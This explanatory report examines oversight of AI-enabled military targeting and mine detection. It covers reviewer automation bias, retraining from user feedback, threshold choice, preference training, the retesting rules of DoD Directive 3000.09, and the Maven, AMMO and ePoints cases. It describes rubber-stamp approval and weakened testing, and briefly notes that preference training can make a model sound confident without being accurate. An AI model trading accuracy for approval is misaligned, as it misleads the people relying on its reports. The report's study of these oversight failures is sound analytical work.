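The 30% is hypothetical, but it falls within the range found in the experiments. If the reviewer let through 8% of the wrong nominations, about the rate at which the cadets followed wrong advice, precision would be 80%. If she let through 65%, the rate for Skitka's students, precision would be 34%. To reach 90% precision, she would have to let through fewer than 4% of the wrong nominations while still approving nine in ten of the real targets.

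Her caution also leads her to reject 18 real targets. The detector missed another 20, so 38 of the 200 are not approved. Before the force had a detector, analysts searching the photographs themselves might have found some of the 20 it missed, but Skitka's result on omissions suggests that they may now stop looking.

A better detector will not necessarily reduce the number of mistakes that get through. Suppose engineers halve the false alarms, so that the reviewer receives 245 wrong nominations instead of 490. If the improvement makes her trust the software more, and she approves 60% of the wrong ones instead of 30%, she still approves 147 of them. Anyone evaluating the system therefore has to test the detector and the reviewer together.

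### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion from evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that such policies require, and that the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can promise that a person will catch the errors in order to adopt a program it could not otherwise defend, and can then blame that person when she misses them. Green wants agencies to show in advance that the program suits its purpose and that the proposed oversight works. He was writing about civilian government, but the argument applies at least as well to targeting.

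The running example shows why people disagree about this. If the force would otherwise strike every nomination, the reviewer prevents 343 wrong strikes. But perhaps no commander would use a detector with 27% precision unless someone reviewed its output. In that case the detector is in use only because review was promised, and 147 wrong approvals follow. Defenders of the system will naturally make the first comparison, and critics may make the second. But analysts without a detector also choose wrong targets, so keeping the detector out of service would not eliminate mistakes.

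Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and arranging it in layers. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, developers monitor the system's performance over many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules. In the example, someone auditing a sample of nominations could discover the 27% precision and raise the threshold or narrow the search, neither of which the officer approving one building at a time can do.

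This is a good reply to the claim that human oversight is useless, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and don't test whether layers prevent more harm than a single reviewer. An agency can also use three layers for reassurance as easily as one. Faas and colleagues cite four things that Sterz and others say an effective overseer must have: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. An officer with a "reject" button and 20 seconds to decide has the power to intervene but probably lacks the knowledge to see when she should.

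A force could test its own reviewers during an exercise. It could add nominations that it knows to be wrong to the usual list, keep the normal software and time limit, and count how many of the wrong nominations the reviewers approve. It needs that number for engineering as well as for legal purposes. If engineers reuse approvals as training labels, the detector will be trained on the 147 mistakes in the example as confirmed targets.

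## How feedback changes a fielded system and what must be tested again

If targeting software nominates a "missile launcher" and an officer rejects it because she can see a crane's arm in the photograph, she prevents one mistaken strike. The software will keep nominating cranes unless someone records her decision, establishes what the object was and uses the correction to produce a new version. Armed forces rarely publish how they do this for targeting systems, but ordinary machine learning practice and American weapons rules imply a fairly definite order of steps.

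### From a rejection to a new version

A useful record of the rejection contains the photograph, the score, the threshold, the model version, the officer's decision and her reason. The reason matters because officers also reject nominations in which the detector identified the object correctly. Suppose a headquarters collects 100 rejected launcher nominations. In 60 cases the object was something else, in 25 it was a launcher parked too close to houses, and in 15 it was a launcher that had since driven away. If engineers label all 100 photographs "not a launcher", 40 of the labels are false, and the retrained detector will tend to miss real launchers, especially near houses.

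An analyst who took no part in the original decision therefore has to check the label. The analyst compares the photograph with other evidence, such as a later picture from a different sensor, and records "launcher", "not a launcher" or "unresolved". Unresolved cases should stay out of the training data, because the model would be trained on a guess in the same way as on a fact. Approvals need the same check, since 147 of the hypothetical reviewer's approvals were mistakes.

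Engineers then add the corrected example to a numbered version of the dataset and record where it came from and who labelled it. They keep other examples aside for testing, but near-identical video frames can easily end up in both sets. A drone that circles a crane for a minute can record over a thousand such frames. If some are used for training and others for testing, the new model can pass the test by recognising that one crane.

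After retraining, engineers run the regression test, but the overall score can hide worse performance on some targets. Suppose the test includes 1,000 launchers, 100 of them under camouflage nets. The old version finds 80 of the 100 under nets and 820 of the other 900. The new version finds 60 under nets and 840 of the others. Both detect 90% overall, but the new version misses twice as many launchers under nets. Engineers will see this only if they decided beforehand to count launchers under nets separately.

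In an operational test, trained staff then use the new version under a realistic workload, because they may check its nominations less carefully if they have heard that it is better. Lawyers and safety officials decide whether the change needs their review, and an authorised official approves the release. A cautious team first runs the new version in "shadow mode", where it processes live data alongside the old version but nobody acts on its nominations. After the release, the team monitors figures such as the number of nominations per day and the share that officers reject. A sudden doubling of nominations can reveal a fault before anyone has confirmed any labels.

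If the new version is worse, the team rolls back to the old one. This requires a saved set of model, threshold, instructions and databases that work together. Staff then have to find and review any nominations from the faulty version that are already on the joint target list. Vehicles out of radio contact may keep running the faulty version until they return.

### Model weights and the training loss

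Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that turn a photograph into a score. The training program looks for weights that make the total loss, a measure of error over all the examples, as small as possible:

total loss = Σ kᵢ × ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the model's score for example i, yᵢ is the label (1 for a launcher, 0 for anything else), and kᵢ is the importance that engineers give the example. A common choice for the error ℓ is −ln(p) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. If the detector gives the crane a score of 0.83, the crane adds 1.77 to the loss when it is correctly labeled 0. If it is mislabeled as a launcher, it adds only 0.19, so training on it would change the model little.

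One correction has very little influence. If the dataset has 20,000 photographs with an average loss of 0.05, the total loss is 1,000, and the crane photograph contributes less than 0.2% of it. Engineers can collect many more photographs of cranes, or they can raise this photograph's importance to 50, which brings its share to about 8%. If they overdo this, the detector may start to reject everything with a long arm, including launchers with their tubes raised. The choice of importance also affects how much each unit's feedback counts. A unit that reports ten times as many rejections as its neighbour will dominate the next version unless engineers compensate.

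### The threshold and the cost of each mistake

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Let M be the cost of missing a real target, F the cost of a wrong nomination, and p the probability that an object is a target. Leaving the object off the list has an expected cost of p × M, and nominating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Nominating is the cheaper choice when

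p > F / (F + M)

If careful reviewers examine every nomination, a false alarm takes some of their time, and a commander might consider a miss nine times as bad. The nomination threshold is then 0.1. If officers approve almost everything they see, a false alarm may kill a family, and she might consider it nine times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 0.9. A commander who shortens the review therefore ought to raise the threshold too, because more false alarms will end in strikes.

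The formula can also be used to work out the ratio implied by an existing threshold. A threshold of 0.2 implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone meant to adopt that ratio. Writing the ratio down would let lawyers and commanders debate it. It wouldn't make any strike lawful, because the law requires an assessment of the particular attack, however bad a miss might be.

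All of this assumes that a score of 0.83 means an 83% chance that the object is a target, which can stop being true when the detector is moved to a new area. Suppose engineers checked the scores on test images, half of which showed targets. In a district where one object in fifty is a target, a score of 0.83 means a chance of about 9%, even if launchers and lorries look the same there as in the test images. The odds fall by a factor of 49, from 4.9 to 1 to about 1 to 10. Retraining can also shift the scores, so engineers have to set the threshold again for each new version.

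### Lists, instructions and staff procedure

A correction to a database has a narrow and predictable effect. If staff add a clinic to a no-strike list that the software checks, the software will block any nomination at those coordinates, whatever its score. The detector does not change, so it may still nominate an identical clinic in the next town. These lists fail for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong coordinate, a clinic that has moved, or a terminal that still holds last month's copy.

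Developers steer a language model partly through written instructions that it receives before the user's question. If officers complain that its summaries leave out doubts, the developers can add a sentence telling it to list the evidence against each nomination. The change takes minutes, but its effects are hard to predict. The model may invent weak objections to fill the list, or shorten its description of nearby houses to make room. It can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so testers need to run each case more than once. A test result applies only to the combination of model and instructions tested, so they need to test again if developers edit the instructions or the vendor replaces the model.

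Sometimes the best response to feedback is to change a procedure and leave the software alone. A headquarters near a port, where cranes are common and could be mistaken for launchers, could require a second photograph of every nominated launcher. The rule can take effect the same day, but people forget it or, if they are new, never hear of it, and software tests won't reveal these lapses.

| What changes | Rough time needed | What it affects | What to test again |
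|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Days to months | Every object the detector scores | Old cases, group by group, then the system with its reviewers |
| Threshold | Minutes | Objects that score between the old and new thresholds | Precision, misses and reviewers' workload |
| Target database or no-strike list | Minutes | The listed objects | Whether every terminal has the new entry |
| Instructions to a language model | Minutes | Potentially every answer | Repeated runs of the same cases |
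| Preference-trained behaviour | Weeks | Potentially every answer | Accuracy, separately from raters' approval |
| Staff procedure | Hours to weeks | Cases where staff follow it | An exercise with the people who will use it |

### Training on preferences

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers fit a second model that gives each answer a reward score, r, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

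P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%.

The formula assumes that each answer has a single score and that only the difference between two scores matters, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The standard version also assumes that all raters share the same scores, and it treats their disagreements as noise. Suppose seven operations officers always prefer a brief recommendation, while three lawyers always prefer one that sets out the doubts. The brief answer wins 70% of comparisons, and the fitted model gives it an advantage of 0.85, a mild preference that none of the ten raters holds. With seven lawyers and three officers, the answer that sets out the doubts would have the advantage instead.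 Choosing the raters is therefore a policy decision, though an engineer or a contractor may make it.

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer. If they like confident summaries and cannot check what is in the warehouse, training will make the model's summaries sound more confident without making them more accurate.

### In the Moment and the choice of whom to copy

In 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early military research, announced a programme called In the Moment. It deals with difficult decisions that have no agreed right answer because trusted experts disagree. Its test case has been medical triage, where medics must decide whom to treat first.

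Researchers first describe decision-makers by measurable attributes, such as willingness to take risks. They then give people and algorithms the same scenarios, adjust an algorithm to match the attributes of a chosen person or group, and examine whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm that decides as they would. As part of this work, Hu and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes (*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, 2024). One attribute was moral desert, meaning how far a patient's conduct should affect his claim to treatment. They used written instructions, without retraining, to steer existing language models towards a high or low value of each attribute.

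This is a sensible way to handle choices on which competent people can legitimately disagree. But a high match score means that the algorithm agrees with the chosen person, who may be wrong. In targeting, the approach could suit a question such as how much risk to accept for one's own troops. It doesn't suit factual questions, such as whether an object is a launcher or a crane. The law also limits what a commander may choose about civilians. Measuring success by willingness to delegate is also risky, because people may hand more decisions to a machine that makes the same mistakes they do.

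A system fitted to particular people may also be changed when those people are replaced. If a bolder commander takes over from a cautious one, staff might refit the software to the new commander. It would then nominate different targets even though its detector had not changed, and testers would have to decide whether it was still the system they had approved.

### Learning in the field

Under periodic retraining, engineers collect corrections, produce a new version and freeze it while others test it. Every copy of that version has the same weights. A system that learns in the field adjusts its weights after each new example or small batch, so it can adapt to a new kind of decoy within hours.

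The drawback is that the first adjustment replaces the version that was tested. If forty drones learn separately, the force soon has forty different detectors and can learn little about the rest from a regression test on one. Nobody may have time to adjudicate the labels, either. An enemy who works out what the system learns from could park painted lorries in front of it as decoys until it ignores real targets.

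Not every change during a mission is learning in this sense. A tracker that updates its estimate of a lorry's speed is applying fixed rules to new data. A language model with a memory of earlier conversations is harder to classify, because its weights stay fixed while its answers change.

One compromise is to let the system gather examples in the field and send them back for use in a normal release. Another is to approve in advance a limited range of changes and the tests each must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration allows such plans for medical devices that use machine learning. A weapon could similarly be allowed, for example, to adjust to fog but never to add a new class of target. Someone would still have to show that the limits work, because an adjustment for fog can also change how the detector treats smoke from a burning house.

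### The retesting clauses of Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires verification and testing of any further changes made to a weapon after its first operational test, to check that they haven't degraded its critical safety features. The directive doesn't mention machine learning, but "any further changes" plainly covers a retrained model.

It is less clear how much testing a retrained model will receive. Testers must look for new "operating states", which the directive defines as variables that reflect the system's status. A gun might have states for searching, tracking and firing. If engineers retrain its detector, the gun may move between the same states as before but fire at different objects. Precision is also not obviously a "critical safety feature" in the way that an off switch is. A narrow reading of the clause could therefore let through a model that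 has become worse at telling launchers from cranes, although the directive's broader requirement for realistic testing counts against that reading.

The Department of Defense's 2012 edition required a regression test of the software after any change. The 2023 edition drops that term and asks for the "best-available" means and methods. It also calls for "appropriate" testing, "as directed by" the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office. The new wording allows better methods than a standard regression test, but their use depends more on that office requiring them.

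The 2023 edition of the directive now requires the service that owns the weapon to arrange monitoring to detect when a change in its design or surroundings calls for more testing. A move from desert to city can trigger new tests even if the software has not changed. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must now also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A programme is much more likely to manage both quick corrections and new tests if it has automated tests and a ready set of old cases.

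A weapon with senior approval needs that approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Ten small updates can together make a weapon substantially different from the approved version, and a programme office will miss this if it compares each release only with the one before.

### Legal reviews of modified weapons

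Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modifications, and it does not oblige states to publish their reviews. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the ICRC argues that they should cover an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and a weapon that has passed a review if it is later modified.

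It is hard to define which software changes count as a "modification" that needs a new legal review. Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen clearly doesn't need one, but adding people with rifles to a detector built for missile launchers clearly does, because it changes what the weapon attacks and which legal rules matter most. Retraining the detector on better photographs of the same launchers is harder to classify. Its purpose is unchanged, but if it now mistakes buses for launchers more often, the lawyers' earlier conclusion may rest on an outdated error rate. A workable rule would require a new review when the targets, surroundings or measured error change, and the regression test would supply the figures.

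The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, not under the protocol. The 2023 directive expressly requires a legal review of an intended "modification", a word missing from the corresponding clause of the 2012 edition. But the 2023 edition is looser about waivers. Under the 2012 edition, an urgent-need waiver of the conditions for senior approval could not cover the legal review. The 2023 edition omits that exception, though a separate clause still requires the services to carry out the review.

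Britain and Australia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. In Britain, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's think tank, conduct the reviews under a process the centre outlined publicly in 2016. The ministry's 2024 rules for AI, *JSP 936*, also call for assurance throughout a system's life, which could catch changes that a single review at purchase would miss. Australia described its review process to UN experts in 2018. Under its "system of control", an update too small to reopen the legal review could still lead to new tests or training. Neither country appears to have published a measurable threshold for when a retrained model needs another legal review.

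### Software outside the directive

Directive 3000.09, including its retesting clauses, probably does not cover headquarters software that only proposes targets. American programmes that build such software normally use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of procedures from 2020 that favours frequent small releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether these procedures include guidance for programme offices on what to do about AI.

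They invented a programme called Targeting AI, which combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, often without a reliable link to headquarters. They followed it and a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights through the planning documents that the pathway requires. For each of five concerns, they judged whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support.

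| Concern | Support for Targeting AI | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI-specific advice sits in supplementary documents that an office may overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Origin of training data, quality of labels, dataset versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
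| Management after release | Partial | Measures of declining performance, and when to retrain or seek new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review point to check that operators can override the system |

The flight planner caused much less trouble, because its data have established owners and its calculations are reproducible. This contrast suggests that the gaps are specific to AI and don't just reflect a pathway that is loose in general.

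Lugo and Davis call one likely result "procedural flattening", in which a team treats a major model change as an ordinary software update. Another likely result is that a team cannot explain a targeting failure, or return to a known good version, because nobody recorded which data produced which weights. In the crane example, engineers might know that version 12 is worse than version 11 but not which batch of labels made it worse.

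The study is limited because its targeting AI is hypothetical and one analyst assigned all the ratings. It also covers only planning, so a real programme may have filled the gaps on its own initiative. The ratings for monitoring, updates and rollback may be too generous, because much of their support comes from a 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office. The memorandum excludes AI that agencies acquire as part of a national security system, and targeting software would normally belong to such a system. The GAO's survey also suggests that monitoring after deployment is uncertain in real projects.

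### New rules on records and incidents

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, may close part of the gap. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), each product must have a file of evidence in which software teams record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". A person must approve any change an AI tool makes to functions that affect safety or security.

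These clauses mainly concern AI that writes code. If a programmer uses a chatbot to rewrite the no-strike check, the instruction requires a record and a human approval. It is less clear that an engineer must record the 20,000 photographs used to train a new detector, since a detector's weights are not code in the usual sense. A broader clause that Harper describes does cover the detector. It requires each part of the department to verify before deployment that an AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks, and to monitor those benchmarks continuously in operation. How much this helps depends on the benchmark, since accuracy on a fixed set of old images could stay at 95% while precision in the field fell sharply.

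Congress may add a duty to report failures. MeriTalk reported that the defence bill the House passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026 would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development through to operation. The bill was still a proposal in November.

Such a programme could be very useful if "incident" includes mistakes that people caught in time. Nobody is harmed when an operator rejects a crane that the system wrongly nominated as a target, but if six headquarters reported 300 such rejections, engineers could identify a fault that no single unit could distinguish from bad luck. If units report only wrongful strikes, the programme will receive far fewer cases, and most will arrive after people have died.

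### The pressure to release faster

Pentagon leaders have meanwhile pushed for faster releases. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January calls for efforts to "weaponize learning speed" and manage "cycle time", the time from one version to the next, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department now treats barriers as "operational risks", in remarks carried by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

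Much of what Directive 3000.09 requires might be open to such a waiver because it is department policy, although the directive has its own waiver procedure under the Deputy Secretary. There is no public record of the board waiving a retest. Hegseth had already weakened the independent test office in May 2025, when he ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. Under the 2023 directive, that office decides what data to collect and which changes need extra tests. With half the staff, it can examine fewer updates, while the number of updates is supposed to increase under the strategy.

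On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. Under it, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The memorandum applies only to counter-drone systems and does not change existing rules on their operational use.

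There is a good case for much of this. The Air Force gains little by repeating a review the Army has already done of the same jammer for the same use. Drones and tactics change quickly, and holding back a detector until it is approved may leave a base undefended. The task force coordinating the work will also keep a shared collection of technical data and hazard assessments, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). That could let one service learn from another's failures.

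The word "material" is a problem because people often discover a retrained detector's new risks by testing it. A rule that demands evidence of a risk before a new review may prevent them from finding it. Whether the ban on repeat reviews applies also depends on the meaning of "configuration". If a configuration includes the model's version number, every retrained model is a new configuration and the ban doesn't apply. If it includes only the gun, the radar and the mounting, a very different model could be used under an old approval. The public descriptions don't make clear which meaning is correct. Services could resolve this by running the regression test on every new version and using the results to decide whether it needs a full safety review.

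The paperwork also favours approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force. It also reports that officials should grant interim or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November asks officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". An official who doubts a new version of a system therefore has to write down the danger of waiting. Time-limited approval could suit machine learning, provided someone examines the field data before the approval expires and is willing to withdraw the system.

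### Estimating fielded performance from tests

A written procedure shows that someone has a duty to test. A signed test report is better evidence because it shows that testers ran a particular version on particular cases. Predicting field performance from that report also requires knowing whether the threshold, the mix of objects and the reviewers' workload will be the same as in the test.

A system that makes no serious error in n independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 faultless trials, the rate could be as high as 1%. In a campaign with 13,000 targets, like the first month of the American war against Iran, a 1% rate would mean about 130 serious errors. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 faultless trials, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version. Engineers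 can reuse old cases to save time, but after many rounds they may have tuned the model to those cases.

Monitoring in the field avoids some of these problems because it uses real objects and real staff. The rate at which officers agree with the software is the easiest figure to collect, but officers may agree because the software is right or because they defer to it. Analysts can estimate precision better by checking a random sample of nominations against independent evidence. With 200 checked nominations, the estimate is accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

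Misses take much more work to measure. In the running example, the detector leaves 9,330 objects unflagged, and 20 of them are real targets. An analyst who checks unflagged objects at random will examine about 470, on average, for each missed target found. Checking objects that scored just below the threshold should find missed targets sooner, but that sample will exclude those with very low scores, such as a launcher inside a barn.

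## How armed forces have updated systems from user and battlefield data

Few armed forces describe how feedback changed a particular system. The best-documented cases are the US Army's work on the Maven Smart System, a US Navy project that retrains underwater mine detectors, and a Ukrainian scheme that gives units new equipment in return for filmed hits. In all three, changes came within days or months. It is much harder to tell whether targeting became more accurate, because the organisations running the programmes mostly measured speed and volume.

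### Maven's first users

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to have AI search drone video. The project's team sent the first algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia before the end of the year. The troops found them useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project.

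In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson described troops' complaints about the project's software. It assessed each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object flickered as the detector lost the object and found it again. It also marked far too much. The project then sent someone who understood drone footage to work alongside the analysts, and they began to try the algorithms again. They had to settle details such as whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, because a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. In a later operation, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed, and some sceptics changed their minds.

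These users were good at finding faults in the display, but engineers can fix those faults without improving the detector. For example, if a detector finds a man in six frames out of ten, the box around him flickers. The flicker is annoying, but it lets the analyst see that the detection is weak. If engineers hold the box steady between detections, the screen is easier to read, but the analyst loses that warning.

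Accounts of Maven's early accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after the troops in Somalia had begun to find it useful. Both could be true, because the figures may come from different sites; the Trajectory article places the first deployment in the Middle East. Accuracy can also be high while most alerts are false, as with the hypothetical detector described earlier.

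### Ninety-day cycles with the XVIII Airborne Corps

In 2020 the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing whether Maven could help directly with targeting. The most detailed public account is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one of the development exercises.

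The Corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles. Officers set goals, companies built or changed the software, and soldiers tried it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and asked which features were useful or frustrating. Managers sometimes gave several companies the same task. ECS Federal, which integrated the system, could add or drop suppliers. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70.

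Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. At other times, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen.

Soldiers can only complain about problems they notice, and a launcher the system misses doesn't appear on their screens. Developers who rely on user sessions will therefore tend to fix false alarms, slow pages and awkward menus before they fix misses. An exercise could make up for this, because the organisers know where they put the practice targets and can count how many the system found, but Probasco reports no such count.

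In the result that attracted the most attention, the Corps's targeting cell of about 20 people reportedly matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco does not specify how performance was measured. The Corps supplied data from the system under an agreement with her research team, so the comparison is largely the programme's own, although an outsider published it.

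The two cells also worked under different conditions, one during an invasion and the other in exercises that the Corps had designed. The count of 20 people presumably excludes the engineers at the 21 companies and the workers elsewhere who labelled training images. The software may still have saved a lot of labour, since it replaced much manual work in finding images, requesting permission and matching munitions to targets. But the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller cell made more or fewer mistakes.

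Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Probasco's study contains no accuracy percentages. The figures in circulation come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Corps. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. These figures are more useful than the staffing comparison because they concern errors and are unfavourable to the system. It is unclear whether they are independent, though, because the summary does not name who ran the tests.

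If both percentages are detection rates, Maven's effect depends on how analysts use it. In an area containing 100 targets, analysts will find 84 without Maven. If they look only at what Maven highlights, they will find at most 60. But if the software lets them cover twice the area, containing 200 targets, they could find up to 120. The commander would then get a longer target list, which would look like an improvement to anyone who counted only the targets found, but the staff would miss more targets in each area they searched.

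The Corps' officers gave the system mixed reviews. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the Corps' deputy commander, graded it a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. In August 2024 C4ISRNET reported the Corps' claim that it could complete a "target pass" in under a minute. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the exercises as the Corps' commander, had judged progress by how efficient targeting was instead of by development milestones. This let the developers abandon bad ideas, but it also gave them more credit for saving time than for finding unnoticed errors.

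The Corps soon used the system in a real war. By May 2022 it was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", packages giving the approximate locations of possible Russian targets. According to Kraus, Maven helped the Corps share 70 of these on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe how he approved the algorithm's conclusions.

The development work changed people's jobs as well as the software. Manson told Hendrix that humans had been involved at six points in the Corps' decision cycle. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and a human was becoming a supervisor at one. A human still made the final decision to strike.

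The U.S. Department of War was still running Scarlet Dragon with Maven in December 2025, and in 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a formal programme of record, which normally brings steadier funding, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). New versions may soon arrive faster than the exercises can test them. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* cites a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memorandum, under which new commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of their public release. With exercises on a 90-day cycle, soldiers could be using a new language model for two months before the next exercise. The company's release date would also trigger these updates, whether or not soldiers had reported problems.

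### The Navy's mine detectors

The US Navy uses unmanned underwater vehicles to look for mines and other threats. AI models on these vehicles pick out suspicious objects in sonar images, but they can go out of date when the seabed or the threat changes. In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, started Project AMMO to retrain the models faster. ExecutiveBiz names the five companies involved as Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. They supplied tools to monitor, retrain and reinstall the models, while the Navy's developers worked on the models themselves.

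Much of the feedback in this project comes from sensors on the vehicles. Monitoring software compares the data they bring back with the data used to train the model. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* describes a tool that detects "data drift", a change in the incoming images. It can raise an alarm before anyone has labelled the new images, for example when a vehicle moves from smooth sand to rocks. The alarm does not measure whether the detector is now making more mistakes. To learn that, someone has to identify the objects on the seabed, perhaps by sending down a diver or a camera.

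The Navy tried the whole process at an exercise in autumn 2023, collecting sensor data, training new models on a wider range of threats and sending the updated detectors back to the operators, according to Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager quoted by ExecutiveBiz. The same report says update time fell by 97%. Verdict (2024), citing a DIU blog post, says it fell from six months to a few days. The figures are consistent, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days.

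The vendors' claims are less consistent. Domino Data Lab advertises that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. An announcement in Defense and Munitions calls the company's platform "dozens of times faster". Fiddler AI's *Fiddler is Selected for DoD’s APFIT Award to Accelerate Mission-Critical AI* repeats the 97% figure. The companies may be measuring different steps, or the process may have improved since the exercise. All of these numbers come from the programme or from firms that sell its tools, but they agree well enough to make a large reduction believable.

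All of them also measure how long an update takes, not how many mines the updated detector finds. Suppose an enemy introduces a new mine, the vehicles pass one a day, and the old detector misses 40% of them. Over 182 days without an update, it misses about 73. If a new version arrives after six days, the Navy would report a 97% cut in update time, but the total missed over the 182 days would be about 20 if the new version misses 10% of the mines and about 64 if it misses 35%.

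Accuracy appears to be a problem. Navy SBIR's request for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, explains that abundant marine life creates clutter in coastal waters and makes automatic recognition worse. Faster retraining might help if the new data include enough of this clutter with correct labels. The Navy could test this by laying dummy mines at known positions and running the old and retrained detectors over the same stretch of seabed.

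### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's "Army of Drones Bonus" scheme, also called ePoints, awards units points for destroying Russian equipment and for killing or wounding Russian soldiers. A unit uploads video of the hit to DELTA, the military's digital battlefield system. Brave1, the government agency behind the scheme, verifies the claim, according to dev.ua. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each submission needs at least two supporting videos. Units spend their points on drones, jammers and other equipment in an online market.

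The scheme mostly changes equipment directly, and it isn't an AI targeting system. A unit that dislikes a drone can buy another model, so manufacturers learn which products frontline units want. The Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market* reports that the first unit to order, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, had over 150 models to choose from and received its drones in six days. In August 2025, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025) gave an average delivery time of 10 days. By then, only about a quarter of the orders, by value, had arrived. The average leaves out slower orders that were still outstanding, so the true wait was probably longer.

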